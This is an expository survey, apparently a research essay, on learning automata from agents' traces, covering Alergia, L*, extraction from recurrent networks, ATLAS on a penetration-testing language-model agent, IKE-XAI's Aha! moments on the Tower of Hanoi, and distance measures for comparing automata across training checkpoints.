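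With too little data, the test can fail to distinguish nodes that should stay separate. At the late checkpoint of the corridor example, only three of the 100 walks go left, so nodes *l* and *ls* have three visits each. The bound for comparing them is 1.57, but two frequencies can differ by at most 1, so the nodes pass whatever the agent does next. If Alergia merges them, the automaton gets a loop, and the agent appears to turn left and then walk any number of steps, or none. Merging *ls* with *r* instead would be correct, and that merge also passes the test, so the choice depends on the order in which the implementation tries the merges or on how it scores them.

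The parameter α limits how often the test separates nodes that behave alike, but not how often it merges nodes that behave differently, so implementations add safeguards. Verwer and Hammerschmidt usually process the most frequently visited nodes first, so that early merges are based on more data. Baumgartner and Verwer, who learn from a continuous stream of data, consider a node for merging only after its visits exceed a threshold, and they undo earlier merges that new data contradict.

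A report also has to name the variant along with the parameter setting, because the parameter's effect depends on the variant. In the formula above, a larger α lowers the bound and leaves more states. *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (2016) reports that in AALERGIA, a variant with a different bound, a larger value leads to more merging and a smaller model.

### What the theory guarantees

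Mark Gold's criterion of identification in the limit describes when enough data will eventually lead an algorithm to the right automaton. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (Habermehl and Loulergue, 2026) defines it through characteristic samples. A characteristic sample for an automaton is a finite set of strings, each labelled as accepted or rejected, from which the algorithm recovers the automaton's language, even if further correctly labelled strings are added. A class of automata is identifiable in the limit if some algorithm has a characteristic sample for every member. It is efficiently identifiable if the algorithm also runs in polynomial time and the samples are easy to compute and grow only polynomially with the size of the smallest correct automaton. Deterministic finite automata are efficiently identifiable.

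This guarantee is of limited use for studying an agent because, as Habermehl and Loulergue point out, in practice a sample may well not contain a characteristic one. The sample would also need negative examples, such as the fact that *ls* is not a complete route. Probabilistic methods use frequencies instead, and their guarantees are statistical. Baumgartner and Verwer prove such a guarantee for their algorithm in the PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework, which requires the learner to come close to the truth with high probability, given enough data.

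Statistical guarantees of this kind depend on how the traces are produced. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016) lists two assumptions behind AALERGIA: the traces are independent of one another, and they come from a system that a finite Markov chain can model. An agent that keeps learning while its traces are recorded violates both, because each episode changes the policy that produces the next. The researcher should therefore freeze the agent at each checkpoint before recording its traces.

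Even with good data, a state-merging algorithm may not return the smallest automaton. Finding the smallest one that fits a given sample is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently, and Verwer and Hammerschmidt add that the problem is also hard to approximate. Efficient identification is still possible because it is only guaranteed for samples that contain the right evidence. *Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata via Q-Learning* (Hosseinkhani and Leucker, 2025) describes an exact alternative, which translates the question of whether an automaton with *k* states fits the data into logical constraints and passes them to a solver. State merging is faster because most of its choices are final, but RPNI, for example, doesn't generally find the smallest automaton. An extra state may therefore result from the order of the merges rather than from the agent's strategy.

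### Learning by asking questions

Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm, published in 1987, obtains missing evidence by putting two kinds of query to a "teacher". In a membership query, the learner asks whether the target accepts a particular string. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete automaton and asks whether the automaton is correct. If it isn't, the teacher returns a counterexample, a string on which the automaton and the target disagree.

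L\* records the answers in a table. Each row is a beginning, and each column is an ending to try after it. Rows with the same answers belong to the same state. In the corridor example, a membership query asks whether a string is one of the agent's complete routes. The learner starts with an automaton that rejects everything, and the teacher replies with *rs*. That counterexample adds the ending *s*, which separates *r* from the start. The next counterexample, *lss*, adds the ending *ss* and separates *l*. The automaton then still accepts *srs*, in which the agent walks a step before it turns. This third counterexample adds the ending *rs*:

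| Beginning | Stop | *s* | *ss* | *rs* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | no | no | yes |
| *l* | no | no | yes | no |
| *r* | no | yes | no | no |
| *ls* | no | yes | no | no |
| *rs* | yes | no | no | no |
| *s* | no | no | no | no |

The rows for *r* and *ls* agree in every column, so they form one state, the same merge that Alergia made. Four of the table's five distinct rows correspond to the states of the hand-drawn automaton. The fifth, *s*, is a trash state for strings that can no longer become a route. L\* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits the teacher's answers, so with a reliable teacher the automaton has no surplus states.

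The number of queries is modest. Muškardin gives the worst case for an efficient modern version as on the order of *kn*² + *n* log *m*, where *k* is the number of symbols, *n* the number of states and *m* the length of the longest counterexample. Equivalence queries are the difficulty, because nobody studying an agent has a teacher who knows the right automaton. Equivalence is undecidable for a black box with an unknown number of states, since even if every string up to a given length gives the expected result, a longer one might not.

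Researchers therefore replace the equivalence query with tests. The W-method can prove equivalence if they know an upper limit on the number of states, but the number of tests grows exponentially. Testing random strings takes less work but tends to miss parts of the system that are hard to reach. Muškardin favours a mixture, in which each test goes to a known state, takes some random steps and then applies inputs that distinguish between states. Neither random testing nor this mixture proves that the automaton is correct.

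### Querying a recurrent network

A recurrent network is a convenient teacher because running it on a string answers a membership query in a fraction of a second. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied L\* to networks that accept or reject strings. To answer equivalence queries, they built a second, rough automaton by dividing the space of hidden states into regions.

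At first the whole space is one region. The method explores the rough automaton and the L\* automaton side by side until they classify a string differently, then runs that string through the network. If the L\* automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, the method splits one of its regions in two. The clustering of hidden states in the previous section fixes the number of groups beforehand, whereas Weiss and colleagues add a region only when a concrete string shows that the current ones are too coarse. Every state in the final L\* automaton is also based on an answer from the network.

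On the seven Tomita grammars, the method recovered the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds. In 54 further experiments with randomly generated languages, it recovered exactly the language of the training data 36 times. The counterexamples mattered greatly in harder tests, where Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to recognise balanced parentheses, a language that no finite automaton can capture completely. Their method found automata that were correct up to eight levels of nesting, but L\* reached only two or three levels when random strings replaced the equivalence check. A version using *k*-means with up to 100 clusters produced automata that approximated the language up to three levels but also accepted some unbalanced strings.

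The method also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings as valid or invalid email addresses. Within seconds, the queries revealed that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The extraction failed, however. After about three minutes, L\* proposed a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton.

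Both results bear on IKE-XAI, which extracts its automata by clustering the hidden states of an auxiliary network. A researcher could instead query that network without running the agent, using a threshold to turn its predictions into yes-or-no answers. The resulting automaton would describe the network more exactly. But L\* queries many strings that the agent would never play and that the network was not trained on. As the email example suggests, some of the extra states could describe the network's mistakes, which a reader would take for the agent's strategy.

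### The price of asking an agent

Putting membership queries to the agent itself is awkward because the agent chooses its own moves. If it is a tabular Q-learner, a researcher can use the table to check whether it would have made each move in a string, which takes almost no time. If it is a robot, or a program that calls a large language model at every step, each answer needs a new run. Muškardin considers the time spent interacting with the system the real bottleneck of active learning. His AALpy library learns a simulated machine with 2,000 states in about a second, whereas learning a three-state model of a real messaging protocol took about 260 seconds.

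Randomness also makes queries harder to answer. L\* requires the same answer each time a query is repeated, but if an agent turns left in only 3% of its runs, a few runs can easily give the wrong answer. Asking whether a route is possible at all doesn't help while the agent explores, because random exploration makes every legal route possible. Active methods for stochastic systems have to repeat queries to estimate frequencies. According to Hosseinkhani and Leucker, active learning also requires nearly unlimited access to the system. To study training, a researcher would need that access to a working copy of the agent saved at every checkpoint.

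One compromise is to answer the queries from recordings. Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, do this for robots that see only part of their surroundings, so the right action can depend on what happened earlier. Their method clusters the robot's observations into symbols and uses a recurrent network to turn each history of symbols and actions into a vector. It then runs an extended version of L\* on the recorded data. Classical L\* treats two rows as one state only if their answers match exactly, while this version requires their vectors to be sufficiently similar.

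The result is a probabilistic automaton whose states correspond to phases of the task, such as reaching or grasping. One of them has a transition back to an earlier state, so the robot can retry a failed insertion. The recordings can come from human demonstrations or a trained policy, but the automaton describes an agent's strategy only if they come from a trained policy. Pan and colleagues use the automaton to control the robot, together with a network that corrects its rough movements, and report gains of up to 27% over end-to-end policies when data are scarce. The method takes its bookkeeping from L\* but shares the main limitation of passive learning, because the recordings provide no real answer to a query about a history unlike any they contain.

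### Letting a language model choose the symbols

All these methods need a small alphabet. If nearly every step of a trace has its own symbol, hardly any two nodes share a continuation, so the automaton stays almost the same as the prefix tree. Muškardin describes the usual remedy, a "mapper" between the learning algorithm and the system that turns the algorithm's abstract inputs into concrete actions and the system's concrete outputs into abstract symbols. Writing a mapper by hand takes a lot of work for agents that type commands and read free text, and two groups have used language models to do part of it.

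*Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) uses a language model to help decide which states to merge. The system records screenshots as an agent operates a computer. When simple image comparisons are inconclusive, it asks the model whether two screenshots show the same state. It built a graph from three successful runs and kept the states that every successful path goes through. Using these states, it correctly classified all 25 further runs as successes or failures, whereas the agent's own reports were 82.2% accurate. All the runs came from one artificial test with a custom extension for a code editor, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the method would work on other tasks. Merging by appearance also differs from Alergia's approach, since two identical screens can require different next steps depending on what the agent has already done.

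*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses Alergia for the merging and a language model only to choose the symbols. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested it on HackingBuddyGPT, an agent that uses a language model to test the security of computer systems. The agent starts with an ordinary user account on a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine and tries to gain administrator rights. The researchers ran the agent 20 times on each of 12 such machines, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as its language model and a limit of 20 turns per run.

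The same language model carries out all three stages of the abstraction. In the first, it reads the steps of all 20 runs in batches and proposes categories. An action gets a category and, where useful, a target, and an observation gets a label that combines how useful the result was with the part of the system it concerns. Different batches produce different names for the same thing, so in the second stage the model merges categories with similar meanings. In the third, it rereads each run and assigns every step one pair of categories from the final list. If its answer is badly formatted, the program prompts it again. The last observation of each run also gets a mark for success or failure.

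Alergia then learns one Markov chain for each machine. Each state of this probabilistic automaton is labeled with an action and an observation, while the transitions carry only probabilities. The chain therefore describes the agent and the machine together, so a transition with probability 0.3 may reflect the agent's choice, the machine's response or both. To isolate the strategy, a researcher could use the variant of Alergia for systems with inputs and outputs, treating the observations as inputs and estimating how likely each action is after them.

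### What the ATLAS models showed

On one machine, an administrator had given the ordinary account far too many permissions. The chain shows that the agent usually began by collecting information about its account or permissions. After looking at its account, it often produced a malformed command, a pattern that is hard to notice in individual traces. When it discovered the excessive permissions, it used them immediately in 30% of cases. Otherwise it kept exploring, although it already had what it needed. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say that the chain doesn't explain why.

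The percentages are rough. If each of the 20 runs reached that state once, 30% means six runs, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 12% to 54%. Small samples also affect which states Alergia merges. At α = 0.05, the bound for two nodes with 20 visits each is about 0.61, so Alergia would merge them even if a symbol followed one of them 80% of the time and the other only 30%. One of the learned chains still has 57 states, probably because Alergia cannot merge nodes with different labels and the list of categories is long. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say the method has an advantage over simpler Markov chains because it can discover hidden states, which depend on the history and not only on the current label. With 20 runs per machine, it probably had little chance to find them.

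A chain of 57 states is hard to read, so ATLAS offers two ways to simplify such chains. The first keeps only the states on the shortest paths to success and removes loops, which reduced the 57 states to seven. In the smaller graph, the agent always explores first, and the decisive step is reading a particular record stored on the machine. The second method keeps the most likely transitions from each state, drops states that can no longer lead to success, and merges groups of states that the agent can cycle through. It reduced another chain from 41 states to seven. Merging can hide important steps. In this chain, one step that mattered for success has its own state but also occurs inside a merged group. Both methods select for success, so the small graphs show how the agent solved the task when it succeeded. They leave out most of its wandering and all of its failures, which may be a large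 part of its usual behaviour.

The only measured results come from a different use of the chains. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues gave two much smaller language models, Ministral 8B and 14B, four kinds of advice drawn from the chains. Each model attempted every machine five times with each kind of advice, for a total of 60 runs per kind. The first kind listed the most common steps to success, taken directly from the chain. For the second and third, a larger language model turned the chain into a short summary or a longer guide. For the fourth, a program tracked the run in the chain and suggested one step at a time.

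| Advice from the chain | Successes, 8B model | Successes, 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Most common path | 1 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| Short summary | 5 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| Longer guide | 5 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| One step at a time | 17 of 60 | 23 of 60 |

With step-by-step advice, the 14B model succeeded at least once on six of the 12 machines. The gains from step-by-step advice are too large to be noise, but the differences between the other rows are less certain. For instance, the larger model did slightly worse than the smaller one without advice. The step-by-step version also prevented repetition and recognised dead ends, which may account for some of its lead. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues didn't test advice written directly from the traces, so it isn't clear how much the automaton added.

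A chain doesn't have to describe the original agent accurately to succeed in this experiment. One that recorded the winning steps correctly but got the agent's wandering wrong could help just as much. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report no measure of how closely the chains match the agent's behaviour, and they leave user studies for future work.

ATLAS describes a finished agent, but the same procedure could work for checkpoints in training if the vocabulary stays fixed. If the language model invented new categories for each checkpoint, the automata would have different alphabets and nobody could compare them. The researcher would have to pool traces from all checkpoints for the first two stages, then label each checkpoint's traces from the common list. This is affordable because, as Lopez-Miguel and colleagues note, only the discovery of categories needs a powerful model, and a smaller one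 can do the labelling. The same model would also have to label every checkpoint, because a different one might sort the same steps differently.

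## What did researchers see when they extracted automata during training?

Chraibi Kaadoud, Bennetot and colleagues (2022) applied IKE-XAI to a Q-learning agent at several stages of its training, with an LSTM as the auxiliary network. They wanted to follow, by observing its behavior, how an artificial agent builds up knowledge, as psychologists do with children. They define knowledge as the facts, information and skills that the agent gains from experience and that help it understand a subject or the world.

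The "implicit" in the method's name also comes from psychology. As Chraibi Kaadoud explains it, people have implicit knowledge when they have learned rules without being aware of them and can't put them into words. The rules are hidden in the order of people's actions, so an observer needs sequences of behaviour to study them. A Q-learning agent fits this description only partly, because although it can't describe its rules, anyone with access to the program can print the table that contains them all.

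### Three, four and six disks

The experiments covered a simple puzzle with three disks and harder ones with four and six. According to *Semantic RL with Action Grammars*, a puzzle with *N* disks has 3ᴺ situations, and its shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. There are six possible moves between rods regardless of the number of disks, so adding disks makes the strings longer without enlarging the alphabet.

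From these formulas we can work out how large an exact, minimised automaton would be at either end of training. At the start, the player makes random legal moves until the puzzle is solved. Because every move can be undone, running a string of moves backwards from the goal leads to exactly one situation. No two situations therefore share any complete continuation, so minimisation can't merge them and the automaton needs one state for each situation. At the end, a player who always takes the shortest route produces only one string, which needs a state for the start and one more after each move.

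| Disks | Shortest solution | States, random play | States, perfect play | Games with an exploratory slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 moves | 27 | 8 | 20% |
| 4 | 15 moves | 81 | 16 | 39% |
| 6 | 63 moves | 729 | 64 | 88% |

The last column describes an agent that has learned the shortest route but still picks a random legal move with probability 0.05, the rate Bennetot and colleagues used in their earlier experiment. With six disks, nearly nine in ten games would contain at least one wrong move. Turning exploration off while recording therefore matters more as the puzzle grows.

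### What changed

In all three puzzles, Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues found that as the agent needed fewer moves on average, the automata extracted from it changed in both their number of nodes and the weights of their transitions. The abstracts of *Explaining Aha! moments in artificial agents through IKE-XAI* don't give episode numbers or node counts, or specify whether the number of nodes rose or fell.

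The table above suggests that the number of states falls during training, but only for minimised automata, and even then it needn't fall steadily. If an agent has mostly stopped wandering but still alternates between two routes, its automaton can need more states than that of an agent that has settled on either route.

The weights are hard to compare across training because they are counts, and an untrained agent plays much longer games. A hundred recorded three-disk games would give a total weight of about 10,000 early in training and 700 at the end. Unless the researcher converts the weights into probabilities, they would drop on nearly every transition even if the agent's preferences at each point stayed the same.

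Shorter games also cover fewer of the puzzle's possible situations. In her slides on the extraction method, Chraibi Kaadoud warns that an automaton built from little data represents only the part of the network's knowledge that those data reveal. A perfect three-disk player visits only 8 of the 27 situations, so the automata may have become simpler during training partly because the games covered fewer situations.

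The differences between successive automata also depend on whether the researchers trained one network on all the recordings or a new one for each checkpoint. Two networks trained on identical data will usually arrange their hidden states differently, because they start from different random weights. With separate networks, some difference between successive automata would therefore appear even if the agent had stopped learning. A shared network avoids this problem, but it learns a blend of early and late play and may distinguish between histories when the distinction matters only in early play.

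### Where they placed the Aha! moment

The conference and journal abstracts define the Aha! moment slightly differently. In the conference abstract, it occurs when the agent's behaviour changes noticeably, which appears as a significant change in the automata before they stabilise. In the journal abstract, researchers identify it by finding the moment from which the representation is stable and the agent no longer learns.

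These definitions can place the Aha! moment at quite different points in training. If the automata followed the same course as the number of moves in Bennetot and colleagues' experiment, the conference definition would allow an Aha! moment early in the sharp fall in moves, while the journal definition would put it at the optimum, perhaps 900 episodes later. The journal definition also assumes that learning stops when the automata stop changing, which needs separate evidence.

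Neither abstract sets a threshold for a "significant" change, so two researchers looking at the same series of graphs could disagree about whether an Aha! moment had occurred.

### Why not just read the Q-table?

One objection to using this method on a Q-learning agent is that the agent's whole policy is already in its table. A researcher could skip the network and the clustering and look up the highest-valued move in each situation. The three-disk puzzle has only 78 legal combinations of situation and move, and the resulting policy could be drawn as a map of 27 points, with an arrow leaving every point except the goal. Unlike the automaton, this map would be exact, and it would cover situations that the recorded games never reach.

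Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues say they designed the method for researchers who can see only a player's moves, as when a person and a machine work together. The Q-learning agent therefore stands in for a player whose internal workings researchers can't inspect, such as a child or someone else's program.

The method is meant for closed systems. I think this is a good answer to the charge that it is pointless, but it also makes the Q-table more useful, because such a method is best tested on an open system, where the right answer is available. At each checkpoint, the researchers could have compared the automaton with the moves that the table prescribes. The abstracts mention no such comparison.

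The objection is also somewhat weaker for larger puzzles. With six disks, the table has 2,184 legal entries, and a map with 728 arrows doesn't explain much. A researcher could still get the agent's 63-move solution directly by following the highest values from the start, but someone would then have to find the structure in the resulting string of letters.

### What counted as an Aha! moment in children

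Three of IKE-XAI's five authors also worked on a companion paper, *On Children’s Exploration, Aha! Moments and Explanations in Model Building*. In it, Charisi, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues looked for behaviour that could reveal an Aha! moment in children aged five to seven. They used psychologists' definition of the term, which excludes patiently searching memory for a method that fits.

In Charisi and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi study, 20 children played alone and with a robot. For one child, the researchers plotted how long each move took and whether it belonged to a shortest solution. At first most moves were suboptimal. After what the researchers called the Aha! moment, most were optimal and the child made them faster. They interpret this moment as the child learning to hold back an impulsive move, which seems to bring the goal closer but doesn't help, in favour of a less obvious one.

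This is weak evidence for a sudden change. It comes from one child, and the researchers chose the dividing point after seeing the whole record. The child also mixed good and bad moves throughout the game. As Charisi and colleagues acknowledge, the study gave children no particular reason to talk about their thinking, so it shows when the child's moves improved but not whether the child saw the puzzle differently.

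Two other studies captured more talk. In one, 16 children composed music in pairs, and assessing and reasoning made up 46% of the 7,063 behaviours the researchers coded. In the other, 86 children took part in sessions where pairs solved the Tower of Hanoi, and the researchers counted how often each child turned to the other about the task. The average was 0.06 times per move without the robot and 0.16 when it joined in, perhaps because the robot sometimes suggested bad moves that the children had to argue about. The paper calls this increase significant but gives *p* = 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Teams also performed better when both children did a similar share of the planning than when one child did most of it.

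From this, Charisi and colleagues drew up a list of signs: performance is unstable, then improves step by step, then settles, and along the way children reason aloud, plan and reflect. An automaton built from moves can capture the signs in performance but not what the children say. The researchers also note that people who train reinforcement-learning agents usually look only for a plateau in the learning curve, and that it isn't always clear how a plateau corresponds to a change in a child.

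### A sudden change in a table of numbers

In the three-disk puzzle, the first four moves of the shortest solution, *bafb*, leave the largest disk on rod 3 and the other two on rod 2. The impulsive next move is *d*, which puts the smallest disk on the target rod. That disk then has to leave again before the middle disk can follow, so the game becomes *bafbdedb* and takes eight moves. Moving the smallest disk to rod 1 instead (*c*) allows the puzzle to be finished in seven.

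Suppose Bennetot and colleagues' agent has learned the detour and has never tried *c* in this situation. The value of *d* is 100 × 0.8³, or about 51, and the value of *c* is still zero, so the agent chooses *d* unless it explores. Three moves are legal and it moves at random with probability 0.05, so it tries *c* about once in 60 visits. That move leads to a situation whose best value is already 80, because the detour also passes through it. The value of *c* rises from zero to 64, and from the next game on the agent prefers the seven-move solution. A minimised automaton of its play without exploration shrinks from nine states to eight.

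The agent's behaviour has changed abruptly, and in the same direction as the child's. But the agent had no impulse to suppress, and only one number in its table has changed. An automaton can record such a switch, but the record would look the same whatever had caused it.

The example also shows why learning curves can hide sudden changes. Bennetot and colleagues repeated their experiments 100 times and plotted the mean number of moves. If each agent switches at a different random time, the mean falls smoothly even though no individual agent improves smoothly. To see the jump, a researcher has to extract automata from a single run, with checkpoints close together. Even then, the researcher may not find a single moment of change, because the agent can make similar switches in many other situations.

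The number of moves can also fall without the agent improving. In some games in the same experiment, an expert program took every second turn, so even an untrained agent needed only about ten moves instead of a hundred. But the agent with this help took 3,000 episodes to reach the optimum, compared with 1,000 for an agent that played alone, because the expert kept it from exploring parts of the puzzle. An automaton extracted from the shared games would describe both players together and make the agent look far more capable than it was.

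Another version of the agent could ask for help whenever its best value was below a threshold. It asked constantly at first. After about ten episodes, it started to play on its own and became less efficient for a while before improving again.

### Grammars inferred while an agent learned

Lange and Faisal's *Semantic RL with Action Grammars* is the closest parallel to IKE-XAI on the Tower of Hanoi. It also tracks a symbolic description of an agent's moves during training, but the description is a grammar that the agent uses. With five disks, the puzzle has 243 states and its shortest solution takes 31 moves.

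The grammar comes from Sequitur, an algorithm that reads a string from left to right and replaces each recurring pair of neighbouring symbols with a new symbol. The new symbols can also form recurring pairs, which creates a hierarchy. *Reinforcement Learning with Structured Hierarchical Grammar Representations of Actions* illustrates this with the string *bafbcdbafecfbafbcdbcfecdbafbcdb*, the shortest five-disk solution. Sequitur finds four routines in it, *bc*, *ec*, *baf* and *bafbcd*, and the last consists of *baf*, *bc* and *d*.

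Replacing each routine with a single symbol shortens the sequence from 31 letters to 11, a compression ratio of about 2.8. Lange and Faisal also track an entropy ratio, which divides the symbols' entropy, or unpredictability, after compression by their entropy before it. If we calculate entropy from how often each symbol occurs, it rises here from 2.45 to 2.66 bits per symbol, a ratio of about 1.09.

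An automaton of the same solution would be a chain of 32 states with the same moves, but readers would have to notice the repetition themselves. The grammar shows that *bafbcd*, the three-disk solution without its last move, occurs three times. But a grammar of this kind generates only one string, so it can't represent an agent that sometimes does one thing and sometimes another.

The letters can also be misleading because they record only the rods, not which disk moves. The grammar treats all three occurrences of *bafbcd* as the same routine, but the fourth letter stands for a move of the largest of the five disks in the middle occurrence and of the third-smallest in the other two.

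Lange and Faisal let the agent learn for 5,000 iterations and then inferred grammars repeatedly, each time giving the agent the five most used routines as ready-made actions. Both ratios rose at first and later fell, which they took as a sign of convergence. They also measured the Levenshtein distance between the agent's five main routines and those of an optimal player. This distance is the fewest letters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another, so it is 2 between *bafbcd* and *bafbded*. As the agent learned, its grammar converged on the optimal one.

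Measuring the distance from the optimal grammar can show that an agent is stuck in a detour, which comparing successive automata can't. Such an agent would produce the same automaton at successive checkpoints, while its distance from the optimal grammar would stay above zero. But this measure requires knowing the optimal solution in advance.

The compression figures are less convincing as a record of the agent's progress. The version of Sequitur in this experiment creates a new symbol only if a pair occurs at least *k* times, and Lange and Faisal steadily lowered *k* during training to suit the shorter games, so the description would have changed even if the agent hadn't. Routines from the grammar also became actions that the agent could repeat with a single choice, so some of the later regularity may come from the actions it was given.

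### Atari agents with ready-made routines

*Reinforcement Learning with Structured Hierarchical Grammar Representations of Actions* applied the idea to Atari games. Christodoulou, Lange and their co-authors paused training, inferred a grammar from the agent's play and added the grammar's routines to the agent's available actions. They used two standard learning algorithms, double deep Q-learning (DDQN) and soft actor-critic (SAC).

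| | DDQN | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 350,000 | 100,000 |
| Steps before the grammar | 75,001 | 30,001 |
| Games improved | 8 of 8 | 19 of 20 |
| Median improvement | 31% | 96% |
| Largest improvement | 668% | 3,756% |

They took more care with the recordings than the Tower of Hanoi experiments seem to have needed. They occasionally ran an episode with exploration turned off, which kept random moves out of the data, and inferred the grammar only from the best of these episodes. The grammar therefore describes the agent's best performances, which makes it fine for finding useful routines but less suitable for describing the agent's usual strategy.

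A large percentage gain can still leave a poor player, because after 100,000 steps plain SAC scored below random play in seven of the 20 games. In *Crazy Climber*, the grammar doubled the score from 3,669 to 7,510, but random play gets 7,340. In *Pong*, both versions did worse than random, and the paper suggests ignoring that result.

The gains also don't show that the grammar had captured a strategy. The biggest one came in *Enduro*, a racing game with sparse rewards. The researchers suspect that long routines helped there because they carried the agent to places it would otherwise rarely reach. Random sequences of the same length might do some of that too, but the tests reported for the game *Qbert* don't include any. Those tests do show that the grammar brought no improvement without one of the added techniques, Hindsight Action Replay. This technique stores each routine both as one action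 and as its separate moves. When the agent makes the same moves one at a time, it also stores them as the routine, so the agent has more experience to learn from.

The agents used their routines, though often only in part. Routines ranged from two moves to more than a hundred, and the program abandoned one when its next move looked much worse than the best alternative. Averaged over the games, the best SAC agents attempted 20 moves at a time but completed about seven. In *Assault*, they attempted 127 moves and completed eight. At least in that game, a routine inferred at one point in training was apparently a poor description of the agent's later strategy.

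### No series of automata for newer agents

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have learned automata at successive checkpoints of a deep or language-model agent to track how its strategy changes. Recent methods could probably do this, but researchers have used them for other purposes. ATLAS, for example, describes language-model agents that are already trained.

Pan and colleagues show an automaton growing step by step, but the steps are successive drafts from the extraction algorithm, not stages in an agent's training. Their example is FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares on which an agent walks to a goal. The extraction starts with a single state. Each counterexample from the recorded walks then adds states, until the automaton contains a fork at square 9 and a state where the two routes meet again, at square 14. The recorded walks stay the same throughout, and the last automaton is the first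 one that fits them. In a series taken during training, every automaton would have to be a finished one, learned from new recordings of a changed agent.

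## When do the automata show that the strategy has stabilised?

*Explaining Aha! moments in artificial agents through IKE-XAI* places the Aha! moment at the point where the extracted automata stop changing. But two automata extracted from the same agent are rarely identical, even if its policy hasn't changed, because each comes from a different recording. A researcher therefore needs a way to measure the difference between two automata, and a threshold below which that difference is just noise.

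### Four ways to compare two automata

Counting states and transitions is the easiest way to compare automata, but it doesn't show what they represent. An agent could replace a four-state strategy with a completely different one without changing either count.

Measuring overlap takes the content into account. The Jaccard coefficient divides the number of items that two sets share by the number of items that occur in at least one of them:

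$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Pawlicki, Dobies and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Deep Q-Networks*, used this coefficient to compare agents in Wumpus World, a grid where the player looks for gold while avoiding pits and a monster. They trained decision trees to imitate three deep Q-learning agents and one agent programmed in logic, then turned every path through a tree into a rule. Two rules matched if the Jaccard coefficient of their conditions was at least 0.6. For example, two rules with four conditions each match if they share three, because they then have five distinct conditions between them and 3/5 is 0.6. The agents succeeded about equally often, but their rules overlapped only partly.

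Some of that difference may come from the trees, since two trees can describe the same choices with different conditions. The coefficient, as Pawlicki and colleagues define it, also compares only the rules' conditions, so two rules could match while recommending different actions.

For automata, the natural items are the labelled transitions, such as "from state 0 to state 2 with *r*". But the state names are arbitrary, because *k*-means numbers its clusters in no meaningful order and a state-merging program numbers states in the order it creates them. State 2 at one checkpoint may be unrelated to state 2 at the next, so comparing the automata by state number is meaningless.

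A fixed numbering rule helps with deterministic automata. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, number the states in the order a breadth-first search from the start state reaches them. If the search always tries the symbols in the same order, two automata that differ only in their state names get the same numbers. But one extra state can shift the number of every state after it.

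A third approach is to check whether both automata accept the same sequences, even if their states differ. A program feeds both automata the same symbols and looks for a sequence that leads one to an accepting state and the other to a non-accepting state. The number of state pairs is limited, so the check always ends. However, the result is only a yes or a no, and one unusual episode can change it from yes to no.

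The total variation distance compares how likely each trace is. If the automata give trace *w* the probabilities *P*(*w*) and *Q*(*w*), the distance is

$$d(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{w}|P(w)-Q(w)|$$

*d* is 0 if each trace has the same probability under both automata, and 1 if they have no trace in common. If someone sees a single trace and has to guess which of two equally likely checkpoints produced it, the best possible guesser is right with probability (1 + *d*)/2.

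### An identical graph and a different strategy

The agent from the first section walks to an office by a short route, *rs*, or a long one, *lss*. Suppose it takes the short route in 90% of its episodes at one checkpoint and in 10% at the next. The two automata have the same four states and four transitions and accept the same two traces. The total variation distance is ½ × (|0.9 − 0.1| + |0.1 − 0.9|) = 0.8, so our guesser would be right nine times out of ten.

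Now suppose that the agent doesn't change, but the extraction splits state 2 into two copies. One copy follows *r* and the other follows *ls*, and each leads to the office in a single step. The automaton has gained a state and a transition, but every trace has the same probability as before, so the distance is 0.

| Change between two checkpoints | States | Transitions in common | Same traces accepted? | Total variation distance |
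|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route falls from 90% to 10% | 4 → 4 | 4 of 4 | yes | 0.8 |
| State 2 splits into two copies | 4 → 5 | 3 of 6 | yes | 0 |
| States 1 and 2 swap names | 4 → 4 | 0 of 8 | yes | 0 |
| Agent used only the short route, then takes the long one once in 100 walks | 3 → 4 | 2 of 4 | no | 0.01 |

In the second row, the new copy has the unused number 4. Breadth-first numbering would reduce the overlap to two of seven transitions, because the office would change from state 3 to state 4.

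Only the total variation distance puts the four changes in a sensible order. The others are still useful for finding out what has changed, since a distance of 0.8 doesn't show that the agent now turns left. Researchers can also make the acceptance test less strict by restricting it to sequences that can occur. Corazza and colleagues had to do this in one experiment, where different training runs ended with slightly different automata. The automata differed only on sequences with two particular actions in a row, and that combination ended the episode, so the difference had no consequences.

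Total variation has its own problems with long episodes. The untrained Tower of Hanoi agent needs about a hundred moves per game. Two recordings of 100 such games would have hardly any complete game in common, so the distance between them would be close to 1 even if the same policy produced both. Automata reduce this problem because they generalise, giving some probability to unrecorded games as well. Automata with loops allow infinitely many traces, so a researcher would have to estimate the distance from samples or compare short sequences of moves, such as all those of length three.

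Long episodes also magnify small differences in each move. Suppose one perfect Tower of Hanoi player never explores and another explores 5% of the time. They differ only in games where exploring leads to a wrong move, so the distance between them is 0.20 with three disks and 0.88 with six. Comparing distances across puzzles of different sizes is therefore of little use, and turning exploration off between consecutive checkpoints would look like a large change of strategy.

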